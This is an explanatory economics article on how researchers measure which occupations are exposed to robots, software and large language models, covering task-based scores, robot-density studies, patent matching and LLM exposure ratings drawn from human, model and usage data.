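# Which occupations are exposed first as AI spreads from language to physical tasks

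## What does it mean for an occupation to be exposed to a technology?

An occupation is exposed to a technology to the degree that the technology could do its work or greatly speed it up. Economists give each occupation an exposure score to study which workers a new technology might affect. Factory robots and office software came first, followed by large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained mainly on text and can write, answer questions, code and operate software. Physical AI, which acts through a robot or a vehicle and has to cope with varied tasks and places, is only now reaching paying customers.

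Whether an occupation is exposed depends on which technology is meant, and different occupations become exposed at different times. LLMs already write code, and *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) reviews usage studies which found that software development is one of the activities people use the model Claude for most. An LLM does little to help someone drive a truck, but a self-driving truck would take over most of that job. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that the developer Aurora had driven 440,000 miles with its autonomous vehicles by June. An LLM can help nurses with documentation, as OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) notes, but patients still need a person at the bedside.

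### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Exposure scores are based on the idea that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, which are units of work such as packing an order or drafting a letter. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) illustrate this in *Tasks at work* with a smartphone. The tasks include designing the phone, making the chips, assembling the parts, tracking the inventory and selling the finished product. For assembly alone, a firm can choose between craft workers, less skilled workers and robots. In this view, machines take over tasks, and occupations shrink, change or grow as a result. A better drill, by contrast, speeds up drilling but leaves the task with the worker.

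del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, give the standard rule for who gets which task. Within a task, the firm picks whichever is cheaper, the worker or the machine. Across tasks there is no such choice, since a car with a welded chassis and no brakes is not a finished car.

The list of tasks usually comes from O\*NET, a free database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It has data on 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*. The statements are linked to about 2,000 detailed work activities, which belong to 325 intermediate and 41 general ones. O\*NET also describes 52 abilities that work requires. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) uses all of them, from depth perception (judging which of several objects is closer) to problem sensitivity (noticing that something is wrong).

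Researchers can score tasks, abilities or work activities. They score a task by whether the machine could do it, or at least halve the time it takes, and an ability by how closely it relates to what the machine is good at. Work activities are broader than tasks and recur across many occupations. Researchers then average the scores within each occupation, often giving more weight to the more important tasks.

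Tasks are closest to what a firm buys a machine to do. Abilities make it easier to compare a surgeon with a crane operator, but employers don't hire for depth perception alone, and a machine could match every ability listed for a job and still fail at the job.

Treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks may also be wrong for some work. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out that the economists who produced the best-known LLM scores acknowledged that a list of tasks may leave out unwritten skills that a competent worker uses. Lund and colleagues add that it may also leave out trust, relationships and the order in which work gets done. They also cite a test in which three recent AI models applied the same scoring rules to the same occupations and disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with physical work.

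### From capability to lost jobs

Five stages lie between a clever machine and a poorer worker, and public debate often runs them together:

1. A machine can do the task.
2. It can do the task at an acceptable cost.
3. Firms adopt it.
4. It displaces workers, meaning that people lose work because the machine has taken over their tasks.
5. Employment or pay in the occupation falls.

Researchers judge theoretical exposure from what a technology could do, so it belongs to the first stage. They judge observed exposure from records of what people use the technology for, which gives some evidence about the third stage. Neither type covers the last two stages. The categories in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publication *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) only rank occupations against one another. BLS warns that they do not forecast employment or wages, or estimate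 how likely adoption or replacement is.

The second stage is easy to underrate, because a machine's work often needs checking. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, build the checking into their cost rule. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *v* the hours of human review and correction that each replaced hour still needs, and *c* the cost of the computing, including failed attempts. The firm hands the task to AI when

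*c* + *wv* ≤ *w*, or equivalently *c* ≤ (1 − *v*)*w*.

At a wage of $30 an hour, with 12 minutes of checking per replaced hour, the computing may cost up to $24. If the checking takes 54 minutes, the limit drops to $3. A task that passes this test is cost-competitive, meaning the machine can do it for no more than the cost of the human labour it would replace. For a robot, *c* would also have to cover the machine itself, its installation and its repairs. The same robot can be cost-competitive where wages are high but not where they are low.

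Trucking shows how far the third stage can lag behind the first. Paxton recounts that self-driving trucks seemed close to takeoff for years but made little progress. The freight carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks that run on Aurora's system, and the manufacturer Roush aims to be building 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). California's first permits, described in Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026), cover testing only, and the Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas and Shukla, 2026) puts the number of American truck drivers at roughly 3 million. Even if each new truck did the work of three drivers, a year's production at Roush's target would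 do the work of about 0.1% of them.

Language work has the same kind of gap, though the tools are much easier to get. Richmond compared how people use ChatGPT at work with what AI could do, and found that use trailed capability in every broad group of occupations. Lee and colleagues would also distinguish whether a tool exists, whether someone has tried it, and whether they have handed it a task for good.

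Adoption need not displace anyone either. A firm can use the machine to help a worker do a task, which is called augmentation, or to fill jobs it cannot otherwise fill. Paxton, for example, describes trucking companies that struggle to find drivers. Sometimes the law still requires a human worker. Richmond notes that court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, yet in most US jurisdictions a human must still certify the transcript.

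Whether high exposure leads to a decline in employment is just as uncertain. BLS expects computer and mathematical occupations, which include software developers, to grow by 7% between 2025 and 2035, compared with close to 4% for all occupations. TechInformed reports that BLS counts demand for AI systems among the reasons. The projection could be wrong, but it shows that BLS, which publishes the exposure categories, doesn't assume that highly exposed occupations will shrink.

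### Three effects that pull against each other

When a machine takes over a task, a firm needs fewer hours of labour to produce the same output. This is called the displacement effect, and on its own it always reduces demand for workers.

Lower costs can also create jobs by increasing sales. Imas and Shukla imagine a calculator factory with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten, and customers still want ten calculators a day, the factory keeps one worker and fires nine. If the lower price leads customers to want 200 a day, it needs twenty workers. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. When elasticity is above 1, cheaper production tends to add jobs in the trade, and when it is below 1, cheaper production tends to remove them. Workers fare badly when a machine is barely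 cheaper than they are, because they lose the task but the price hardly falls, so few new sales follow.

New tasks are the third effect. Technologies create work that nobody did before, such as programming or operating drones, and people usually do it before machines do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call this reinstatement in *Automation and New Tasks*. It has been large over the long run. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about six in ten Americans employed in 2018 had a job title that was unknown in 1940. But reinstatement isn't automatic, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their study partly to faster displacement and partly to weaker reinstatement.

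Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo measure both task losses and task gains by following 500 groups of US workers, sorted by traits such as education, age and sex, from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12% relative to other groups and its hours per person fell 8.2%. A group that gained 10% in new tasks had an 8.5% rise in relative wages and a 26% rise in hours. Because these are comparisons between groups, they cannot show whether workers as a whole gained. They do suggest that gaining or losing tasks matters a great deal to the workers affected, and those who gain tasks may not be those who lose them.

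Job losses tend to show up in payroll data before job gains do, because new products need customers and new firms take years to hire. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden increase in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. When the same increase is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent.

### The depot clerk

An invented example brings these pieces together. A clerk at a freight depot spends 50% of the working week on records, 30% moving goods and 20% settling disputes with drivers. Suppose an LLM could do all of the record-keeping, a robot could do all of the moving, and neither could settle a dispute. The clerk's exposure is the sum of the time shares of the tasks that a machine could do:

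- exposure to language models: 0.5
- exposure to robots: 0.3
- exposure to either: 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8

We can add the two shares of the week only because the machines do different tasks. If both machines could keep records, the half of the week spent on record-keeping would still count only once.

A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 in every 100 clerks will be out of work. If 100 such clerks each work 40 hours a week, the score alone does not determine how many of those 4,000 hours employers will still need.

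| What happens | Hours of clerk work per week | Full-time clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 4,000 | 100 |
| Software halves the time that records take | 3,000 | 75 |
| The same, and depot traffic grows by a fifth | 3,600 | 90 |
| The same, and clerks gain 200 hours of new work on errors the software flags | 3,800 | 95 |
| Machines do all records and all moving; traffic stays flat | 800 | 20 |

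Only the last row gives the 80%. That result requires both machines to do their tasks completely and cheaply, every depot to buy both, traffic to stay at its current level, no new work to appear, and depots to pool the remaining work. If each of the 100 clerks works alone at a separate depot, and drivers turn up with complaints all day, no depot can employ a fifth of a clerk, and all 100 might stay.

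The middle rows don't guarantee that jobs will be saved, because they depend on traffic growing. Clerks' wages are a small part of the cost of shipping, so cheaper clerks would probably do little to increase traffic, and a rise of a fifth would have to come mostly from other causes. To keep all 100 jobs after the software arrives, without any new tasks, traffic would have to grow by a third.

Adding up time shares also ignores how tasks depend on one another. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model jobs in which output is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task spoils the whole. Suppose a worker splits nine hours equally over three tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. Output is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine takes over one task at quality 3, the worker can spend 4.5 hours on each of the others, and output rises to 3 × 4.5 × 4.5,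 or about 61. Even a machine of quality 1.4, less than half the worker's original quality, raises output slightly. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores based on addition overstate displacement in such jobs, and that the worker's pay can rise. This seems only partly right for the depot clerk, because they assume that more time always improves quality, and spending another hour on a settled dispute doesn't improve the outcome.

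The score can also understate job losses. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes a distinction by Garicano, Li and Wu between strong bundles, whose tasks have to stay together, and weak bundles, whose tasks firms can separate. If disputes are only weakly tied to the rest of the clerk's job, the depot can pass them to a supervisor, and all 100 clerks lose their jobs. Firms have a reason to do this, according to Imas and Shukla, because removing the last task in a job saves a whole salary, while removing one task among twenty saves very little. An exposure of 0.8 therefore doesn't predict how many jobs will be lost or set an upper limit on the losses.

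Pay can change even where the jobs remain. If record-keeping was the part that took training, automating it lets more people do the remaining work, and wages may fall. If it was the easy part, the clerks who stay are those who are good with angry drivers, and their wages may rise.

The combined score also doesn't show when each technology will arrive. The language model could arrive years before a robot that can move mixed goods around an ordinary depot. Once software has taken over the records and the remaining clerks spend their weeks on the other two tasks, moving goods makes up 60% of the job. The job's exposure to robots has then doubled, from 0.3 to 0.6, without any progress in robotics.

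## How was exposure to industrial robots and software measured, and who lost work?

Economists first scored occupations for automation by how routine the work was. A task is routine if a programmer can write out its steps in advance, as with tracking inventory. Describing a photograph is non-routine because people do it easily but can't explain how. Autor, Levy and Murnane drew this distinction in 2003 to explain which work computers had taken over. Both offices and factories have routine and non-routine jobs. A payroll clerk and a machine operator do mostly routine work, while a manager and a janitor do not.

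### Routine-task intensity

Autor and Dorn (2012), in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization*, reduced the idea to one number per occupation, its routine-task intensity (RTI):

RTI = ln *R* − ln *M* − ln *A*

*R*, *M* and *A* are the occupation's scores for routine, manual and abstract tasks in 1980, and ln is the natural logarithm. The scores come from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalogue that preceded O\*NET. "Manual" here covers only physical work that a person has to keep adapting to the surroundings, such as driving, so repetitive assembly counts as routine.

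Suppose a clerk scores 6 for routine tasks, 1 for manual and 2 for abstract. The clerk's RTI is ln 3, or about 1.1. A manager with scores of 2, 1 and 8 gets −1.4, and a janitor with 2, 4 and 1 gets −0.7. The manager and the janitor both score far below the clerk, though their jobs have little else in common. Because the formula adds one logarithm and subtracts two, doubling all three scores lowers the RTI by about 0.7. A job that is demanding in every respect is therefore rated less routine than an easier job with the same mix of tasks.

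The routine jobs that shrank were mostly in the middle of the pay scale. *Inequality and Specialization*, an earlier draft of the same research, follows local labour markets from 1950 to 2005. In the 1990s, low-skill and high-skill jobs both gained employment share and relative pay, so a graph of growth against skill forms a U, a pattern economists call job polarization. The draft attributes this to the automation of routine clerical and production tasks, which pushed workers towards other kinds of work. Much of the growth at the bottom came from in-person services that require little education, such as cleaning and food service.

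Dorn, Autor and Hanson, who compared the effects of technology with those of import competition, found the same movement out of clerical and production jobs within each sector. They also found that technology seemed to act mainly by automating factory production at first, and later by computerizing information work in services. That earlier wave reached factory work before office work, the opposite of the order in which AI is spreading.

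An occupation can shrink without anyone being fired, because firms can cut jobs by not replacing workers who retire or leave. The RTI describes the work rather than the machine that does it, so it cannot separate the effects of welding robots from those of spreadsheets.

### Robots per thousand workers

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) counted industrial robots using surveys of robot suppliers by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. The federation defines an industrial robot as a machine that is automatically controlled, reprogrammable and able to do several jobs, which excludes looms, cranes and conveyor belts. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot for every thousand workers, and western Europe added 1.6. Carmakers had 38% of all the robots, and electronics firms had 15%.

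The federation's counts are by industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to work out how exposed each local area was. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are areas within which most people both live and work. The exposure of zone *c* is

exposure of *c* = Σ (share of *c*'s workers in industry *i*) × (robots added per thousand workers in industry *i*),

where the sum runs over 19 industries. If a tenth of a zone's workers are in an industry that added 20 robots per thousand workers, and everyone else is in industries that added none, the zone's exposure is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The full version first subtracts the robots that an industry would have needed just to keep pace with its growing output, but this makes little difference outside electronics.

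In many parts of the country exposure rose by less than 0.7 robots per thousand workers, while in parts of the Rust Belt and Texas it rose by five to ten. A welder and a hairdresser in the same zone have the same score. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so the score was predicted from the local mix of industries. To check it, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at integrators, the firms that install and program robots, and found more of them in more exposed zones.

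Comparing zones in this way could easily mislead. If a union wins higher wages at American car plants, for example, the owners might buy robots and also cut jobs that no robot has taken. A local recession could also affect both robot purchases and jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore looked at which industries had installed robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, all of which were ahead of the United States in robotics. When carmakers in both Europe and the United States add robots, the likely reason is that robots have become better at building cars, rather than that American carmakers are in trouble. They used the European figures and each zone's mix of industries in 1970 to predict the zone's exposure to American robots, then related only the predicted part of that exposure to changes in jobs and wages.

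This technique, called an instrumental-variable estimate, fails if something else hit the same industries on both continents. Chinese imports are the obvious candidate, but controlling for them hardly changed the results. The more exposed zones also had not been doing worse than the others between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived.

For each extra robot per thousand workers, the share of a zone's population in private employment fell by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages fell by 0.77%, relative to other zones. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and on building sites that disappeared because local people had less to spend. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the rise in Chinese imports over the same period had about two and a half times as large an effect on local employment.

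A comparison between zones leaves out benefits that reach the whole country, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo used an economic model to include these benefits and estimated national losses of about 0.2 percentage points in employment, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and 0.42% in wages. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on assumptions, such as robots cutting costs by about 30%.

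### Who lost work to industrial robots

Job losses were heaviest among machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders, and in the industries with the most robots. For each extra robot per thousand workers, the employment rate fell by 0.57 percentage points for men and 0.34 for women. Men's losses were mainly in manufacturing and women's mainly outside it, which suggests that many of the women lost work because local spending fell rather than because robots replaced them. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had stopped looking for one.

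Wages fell mostly in the lower part of the distribution, but among workers without a college degree the losses reached the 85th percentile, so fairly well-paid factory workers lost too. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised to find no gain for people with a master's degree or doctorate. They also found no clear evidence of job growth in other occupations in the same zones.

The people who lost work were largely in routine manual jobs, as expected from the RTI. But across industries, the correlation between robot adoption and the share of routine tasks was almost zero (−0.01), and within manufacturing it was slightly negative. Much routine work was in industries that adopted few robots, such as textiles and printing. A worker's exposure also depended on whether they worked in a car plant, so an occupation's routineness was a poor guide to whether robots would reach it in these years.

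One weakness of the study is that carmaking's share of local jobs explains 67% of the differences in exposure between zones, so other problems in the car industry could be mistaken for effects of robots. To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo split exposure into robots in car plants and robots everywhere else. An extra robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points if it was in a car plant and 0.37 if it was elsewhere, a difference well within the margin of error. The American data are also limited, because the federation broke down US robots by industry only from 2004. The main estimates therefore extrapolate from three years of American figures to cover fourteen.

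Other studies found that robots did not significantly reduce total employment. *Labour-Saving Automation and Occupational Exposure* (Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues, 2021) reviews two of them, by Graetz and Michaels and by Dauth and colleagues, which also found that robots reduced the share of jobs held by low-skilled workers. Studies of individual firms often find that firms with robots hire more people, partly because they take customers from competitors, which then cut jobs. The evidence that robots hurt less-skilled factory workers is much stronger than the evidence that they reduced total employment.

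### Webb's patent scores

Robot counts rank places and industries. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, wanted to rank occupations, and to do it in the same way for robots, software and AI. He used patents, on the reasoning that their titles describe what inventors are trying to get machines to do. His procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the patents for a technology by keyword. For robots, the word "robot" has to appear in the title or abstract. For AI, the keywords include "neural network" and "deep learning".
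2. Pull out each verb and its object from the patent titles. "Method for diagnosing diseases" gives the pair (diagnose, disease).
3. Do the same with the task statements in O\*NET. A doctor's task, "Interpret tests to diagnose patient's condition", gives (interpret, test) and (diagnose, condition).
4. Replace the nouns with broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that "disease" and "condition" can match.
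5. Score each task pair by how common similar pairs are in the patent titles. If pairs like (diagnose, condition) make up 0.1% of all pairs from AI patents, the score is 0.001.
6. Average the scores over the whole occupation, giving more weight to tasks that are more frequent, important and relevant.

Webb illustrates the scoring with precision agriculture technicians, who use sensors and satellite data to advise farmers. One of their tasks is to analyze geospatial data to determine what it implies for farming. For AI, "analyze data" scores 0.469% and "determine implications" scores 0.837%. Another task, maintaining records, scores zero. If the job consisted of only these two tasks, with equal weight, its AI exposure would be (0.469 + 0.837 + 0) / 3, or about 0.44%. The first task counts twice only because its description contains two verbs, so O\*NET's wording affects the result.

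The next table gives the patents and rankings from Webb's 2019 draft. The figures on education and on past changes in jobs and wages come from his 2020 version, as summarized by Fossen, Samaan and Sorgner (2022) in *How Are Patented AI, Software and Robot Technologies Related to Wage Changes*. These figures compare an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

| | Robots | Software | AI |
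|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | 114,496 | 1,371,026 | 16,485 |
| Common verbs in titles | clean, weld, move, carry | record, store, reproduce | recognize, predict, detect |
| Most exposed occupations | low-wage | middle-wage | high-wage, with a peak near the 90th percentile |
| Education of exposed workers | low | fairly low, with a weaker pattern than for robots | high |
| Difference in employment share, 1980–2010 | 9–18% decline | 7–11% decline | no estimate |
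| Difference in wages, 1980–2010 | 8–14% decline | 2–6% decline | no estimate |

The employment share is the occupation's share of the jobs in its industry, so a general decline in manufacturing cannot by itself produce these results. Men work in occupations more exposed to all three technologies than women do. Tasks that involve dealing with other people are not highly exposed to any of the three, and Webb found low AI exposure for home health aides, flight attendants and fitness trainers. Power plant operators, chemical engineers and credit analysts had high AI exposure.

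The robot and software rows broadly match the older studies, with both showing losses in low-paid manual work and middle-paid office work. But Webb's scores reflect more than how routine an occupation is. Five measures of routineness explain 38% of the variation in his robot scores and only 14% in his software scores.

### What a patent can show about a job

A patent is weaker evidence of capability than a working machine, because it shows only that somebody worked on a problem, not that the machine worked well or that anyone bought it.

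A match between a patent and a task also doesn't show whether the machine would replace the worker or help. Astronomers rank high for exposure to AI because they use it, and Webb doubts that it will replace them. Montobbio and colleagues found the same problem with robots. When they compared the full text of robot patents with O\*NET tasks, the best matches were robotics engineers and technicians, who build and maintain the machines.

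To find jobs that robots might replace, Montobbio and colleagues selected only robot patents they identified as labour-saving, and compared tasks with the official descriptions of those patents' technical categories. This moved material movers, vehicle mechanics and some production workers to the top of the ranking. The most exposed tenth of the similarity distribution covers about 12.6 million American jobs, or 8.6% of employment. Between 1999 and 2019, more exposed occupations had lower pay and slower growth in pay and employment. That supports Webb's finding that robots are aimed at low-wage work. It doesn't fit the U-shape of job polarization, because the worst-paid occupations were the most exposed.

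Matching short phrases can also produce errors. Montobbio and colleagues argue that titles reveal little about what an invention does and that verb-noun pairs produce many false matches. For example, diagnosing a patient's condition and diagnosing a machine's condition yield the same pair. Webb chose titles because the rest of a patent contains much technical detail unrelated to its purpose. He has some evidence that this works, since his method agreed with a careful hand classification on 95% of lawyers' tasks, weighted by the time they take. But that check covers only one occupation, and its tasks are unusually easy to put into words.

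Timing is a more serious problem. Webb set no limit on filing dates, and as Fossen and colleagues note, most of the patents date from this century, but the job losses he links to them begin in 1980. Many of the patents therefore came after the losses they are supposed to explain. His historical estimates make more sense if the patents show which tasks engineers had been trying to automate for decades, so that recent filings can serve as a proxy for older machines. On that reading, the estimates show that exposure to robots and software was correlated with decline in an occupation, but not that any particular invention caused it.

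The delay between a patent and its effect on jobs makes this worse. In *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution*, Meindl and colleagues (2021) matched more than 15 million patents filed since 1970 to O\*NET tasks. They separated patents on connected, data-driven technology, including AI, from conventional patents. They found that exposure to the connected kind may reduce job growth, and that the effect appears 10 to 20 years after filing. On that schedule, a robot patent filed in 2010 would start to affect employment between 2020 and 2030. They also found that construction and production work was exposed mainly to conventional patents, and suggest that ordinary machinery may drive automation in the near term.

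The delay would be much too long for LLMs, which people can use in a browser on the day of release. Webb's AI score doesn't measure exposure to them anyway. His 2019 draft uses a patent file from October 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and defines AI as the kind of machine learning that recognizes images or predicts faults. That may be why keeping records scores zero. Still, the high-wage ranking for AI was a good early sign that the technology would affect different workers than robots did.

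### Did exposed workers' wages fall after 2011?

Webb had no AI-era data on wages, so in his 2020 version he assumed that AI would lower pay in exposed occupations as robots and software had. Fossen and colleagues tested that assumption using the Current Population Survey, a large official survey of American households. They calculated how each person's hourly wage changed from one year to the next and compared those changes with Webb's three scores for the person's original occupation, controlling for other influences on pay.

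As before, workers more exposed to robots or software tended to have worse wage changes between 2011 and 2021, while those more exposed to AI had better ones. The link between AI and rising wages was stronger in services than in manufacturing, and stronger in 2016–2021 than in the previous five years. The link between robots and falling wages appeared in manufacturing and weakened somewhat over time. Leaving out the pandemic years did not overturn these results.

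Fossen and colleagues cautiously suggest that AI was changing jobs and adding tasks more than it was replacing people. But results depend heavily on which exposure score is used. Fossen and Sorgner found slower wage growth among workers whose jobs Frey and Osborne had rated as easy to computerize, based on expert judgement. Both findings could be true because the two scores identify different workers.

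Rising wages in AI-exposed occupations also don't prove that AI raised them. Most of these workers were well paid and highly educated, and demand for them could have grown for other reasons that the controls miss. Hourly wage data also exclude people who lose a job and don't find another, so the true losses from robots and software were probably larger than the wage figures suggest.

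## How is exposure to large language models measured?

Webb's AI score came too early to cover LLMs, so economists built new measures after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Most of these measures use one of four designs. Two designs measure theoretical exposure by having people or AI models judge what an LLM could do. The other two measure observed exposure, using records of what people do with a chatbot. All four use O\*NET to link the technology to occupations.

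### Judging abilities or judging tasks

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, score abilities. They adapted an index that they had published in 2021 for AI in general. It covers ten AI applications, among them image recognition, translation, video games and language modelling, and the 52 abilities in O\*NET. Survey respondents judged how closely each application relates to each ability. The exposure of ability *j* is

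*A*(*j*) = Σ *α*(*i*) × *x*(*i*, *j*),

where the sum runs over the ten applications, *x*(*i*, *j*) is the relatedness of application *i* to ability *j*, and *α*(*i*) is the weight on that application. The exposure of occupation *k* is then an average over its abilities:

exposure of *k* = Σ *A*(*j*) × *w*(*j*, *k*) / Σ *w*(*j*, *k*),

where *w*(*j*, *k*) is the ability's prevalence in the occupation times its importance. In the 2021 index every application had a weight of 1. For the LLM version, Felten and colleagues kept the 1 for language modelling and set the other nine weights to 0.

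Suppose there were only two abilities, oral expression with an exposure of 0.8 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 0.1. If a telemarketer's weights for them are 12 and 2, the telemarketer's score is (9.6 + 0.2) / 14 = 0.7. If a surgeon's weights are 12 and 12, the surgeon's score is (9.6 + 1.2) / 24 = 0.45. Both jobs need the same level of oral expression, but the surgeon's score is lower because surgery also needs steady hands.

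Telemarketers rank first in the LLM version, and 14 of the next 19 occupations are college and university teachers of subjects such as English, history and law. The 2021 index had genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries at the top. But across all occupations, the two versions have a correlation of 0.979, so discarding nine of the ten applications hardly changes the scores. The scores probably depend mostly on how much a job relies on mental rather than physical abilities, and not much on the particular kind of AI.

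Relatedness is also a weak test, because someone can agree that language modelling has a lot to do with oral expression without believing that a machine could give a history lecture. Felten and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They point out that an LLM might give a telemarketer useful prompts during a call or make the call itself, and their score is the same in both cases.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, score tasks, and their test is more demanding. Could an LLM cut the time that a worker needs for the task by at least half, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about? Raters gave each task one of three labels:

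- **E0, not exposed:** an LLM would not halve the time.
- **E1, directly exposed:** an LLM alone, used through something like ChatGPT, would halve it.
- **E2, exposed with software:** an LLM alone would not be enough, but software built on top of one could halve the time. A legal research tool that looks up real cases is software of this kind. The label also covers tasks that need image tools.

Eloundou and colleagues admit that the threshold of one half is somewhat arbitrary. They set it high partly because they expected the time savings in real workplaces to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

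To turn labels into a score for an occupation, they had to decide how much an E2 task should count. Take an occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are directly exposed, four need extra software and three are not exposed. The score can be any of the following:

- software-dependent tasks count for nothing: 3 / 10 = 0.3
- they count for half: (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.5
- they count fully: (3 + 4) / 10 = 0.7

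Eloundou and colleagues published three versions of their measure, which differ in how they count tasks that are exposed only with additional software. They estimate that 3% of American workers have at least half of their tasks exposed if these software-dependent tasks are excluded, 19% if they count for half, and 49% if they count fully. They mostly used the middle version, reasoning that the software would require further investment.

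One of the two sources of labels was a group of human raters, made up of the researchers themselves and contractors who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They knew LLMs well but had no special knowledge of most of the occupations. They mainly labelled general work activities without seeing the occupation, which caused some odd results. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks at a window and an online merchant who emails a confirmation, but an LLM is much more useful to the merchant.

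The other rater was OpenAI's model GPT-4, which labelled each task paired with its occupation. GPT-4 and the humans agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each put only about 15% of tasks in that class. The correlation between their labels was only 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when tasks exposed only through additional software counted fully, so the two agreed much better on whether LLMs and the tools around them could ever speed up a task than on whether ChatGPT alone could do so in 2023.

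The human and GPT-4 ratings also differ on which occupations are most exposed. With half credit for tasks that need additional software, the human ratings are highest for survey researchers (84%), writers and authors (just over 82%), and interpreters and translators (82%). GPT-4's ratings are highest for mathematicians (100%), blockchain engineers (97%), and court reporters (96%).

### How much should unbuilt software count?

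In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested how much these choices matter by counting the American workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The invented ten-task occupation would count only if software-dependent tasks got more than half credit.

Mouchel and colleagues also produced new ratings by having seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, label 18,796 task-occupation pairs. These labels were for exposure to a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and work in ordinary office software. The researchers gave each model recent news and research passages about AI, along with survey data on working conditions in the occupation. They instructed it to break the task into steps and base its label on the steps that take up most of the worker's time. They then combined the seven ratings, once with equal weights and once with weights that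 bring the result closer to recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

| Credit for software-dependent tasks | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New ratings, equal weights | New ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Both new versions of the ratings show more exposed workers than GPT-4's ratings when software-dependent tasks get no credit, and fewer when those tasks get full credit. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the classes that depend on extra software or image tools, while the seven new models put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven also rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did.

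Mouchel and colleagues conclude that the largest difference from the 2023 benchmark is how much credit a task gets when LLMs can help with it only through additional software. They also conclude that no data can settle the right amount, because it depends on what the score is for. This seems correct. A city planning next year's retraining courses has little reason to count software that nobody has built, while a student choosing a career has good reason to count some of it. But the choice matters less as developers build the software or LLMs stop needing it, because the tasks then become directly exposed and get full credit under every version of the score. This may already be happening. Going from no credit to full credit multiplies the 2023 count by more than 13, but the new counts by only about 3.5 and 5.

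Other choices also change the totals. Adding the news passages, the survey data and the instruction to break tasks into steps lowers the equal-weights count of exposed workers at half credit from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. Fitting the ratings to Claude use lowers the count further. About 92% of tasks have a recorded use of zero, so the best fit puts half of the total weight on the model that gave the lowest ratings.

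Scores for individual occupations can change a lot. Court reporters score 0.96 in GPT-4's ratings but 0.21 in the version fitted to Claude use. The score for general pediatricians drops from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for market research analysts rises from 0.50 to 0.89. Most of the large drops are in jobs that depend on physical presence or live interaction, which makes sense. But nobody with experience of these occupations has checked the new labels, so it's hard to say how far the court reporters' score should have fallen.

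### Counting what people use chatbots for

Usage records avoid some of this guesswork. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic published such a measure, called observed exposure, in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). It uses conversations on Claude's website and requests that other software sends to Claude automatically. A task's score is the product of three numbers:

- 1 if the records contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, otherwise 0
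- 1 if Eloundou and colleagues rated the task as exposed, directly or with software, otherwise 0
- a weight between 0.5, if people only use Claude to help them, and 1, if Claude does the task by itself

The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time each task takes. Suppose the ten tasks in the invented occupation take equal time. Claude does two by itself, helps with two more, and has no recorded role in the other six. Observed exposure is then (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.3.

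Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, and data entry keyers are also near the top, at 67%. Occupations that score zero, including cooks, lifeguards and dishwashers, employ 30% of workers.

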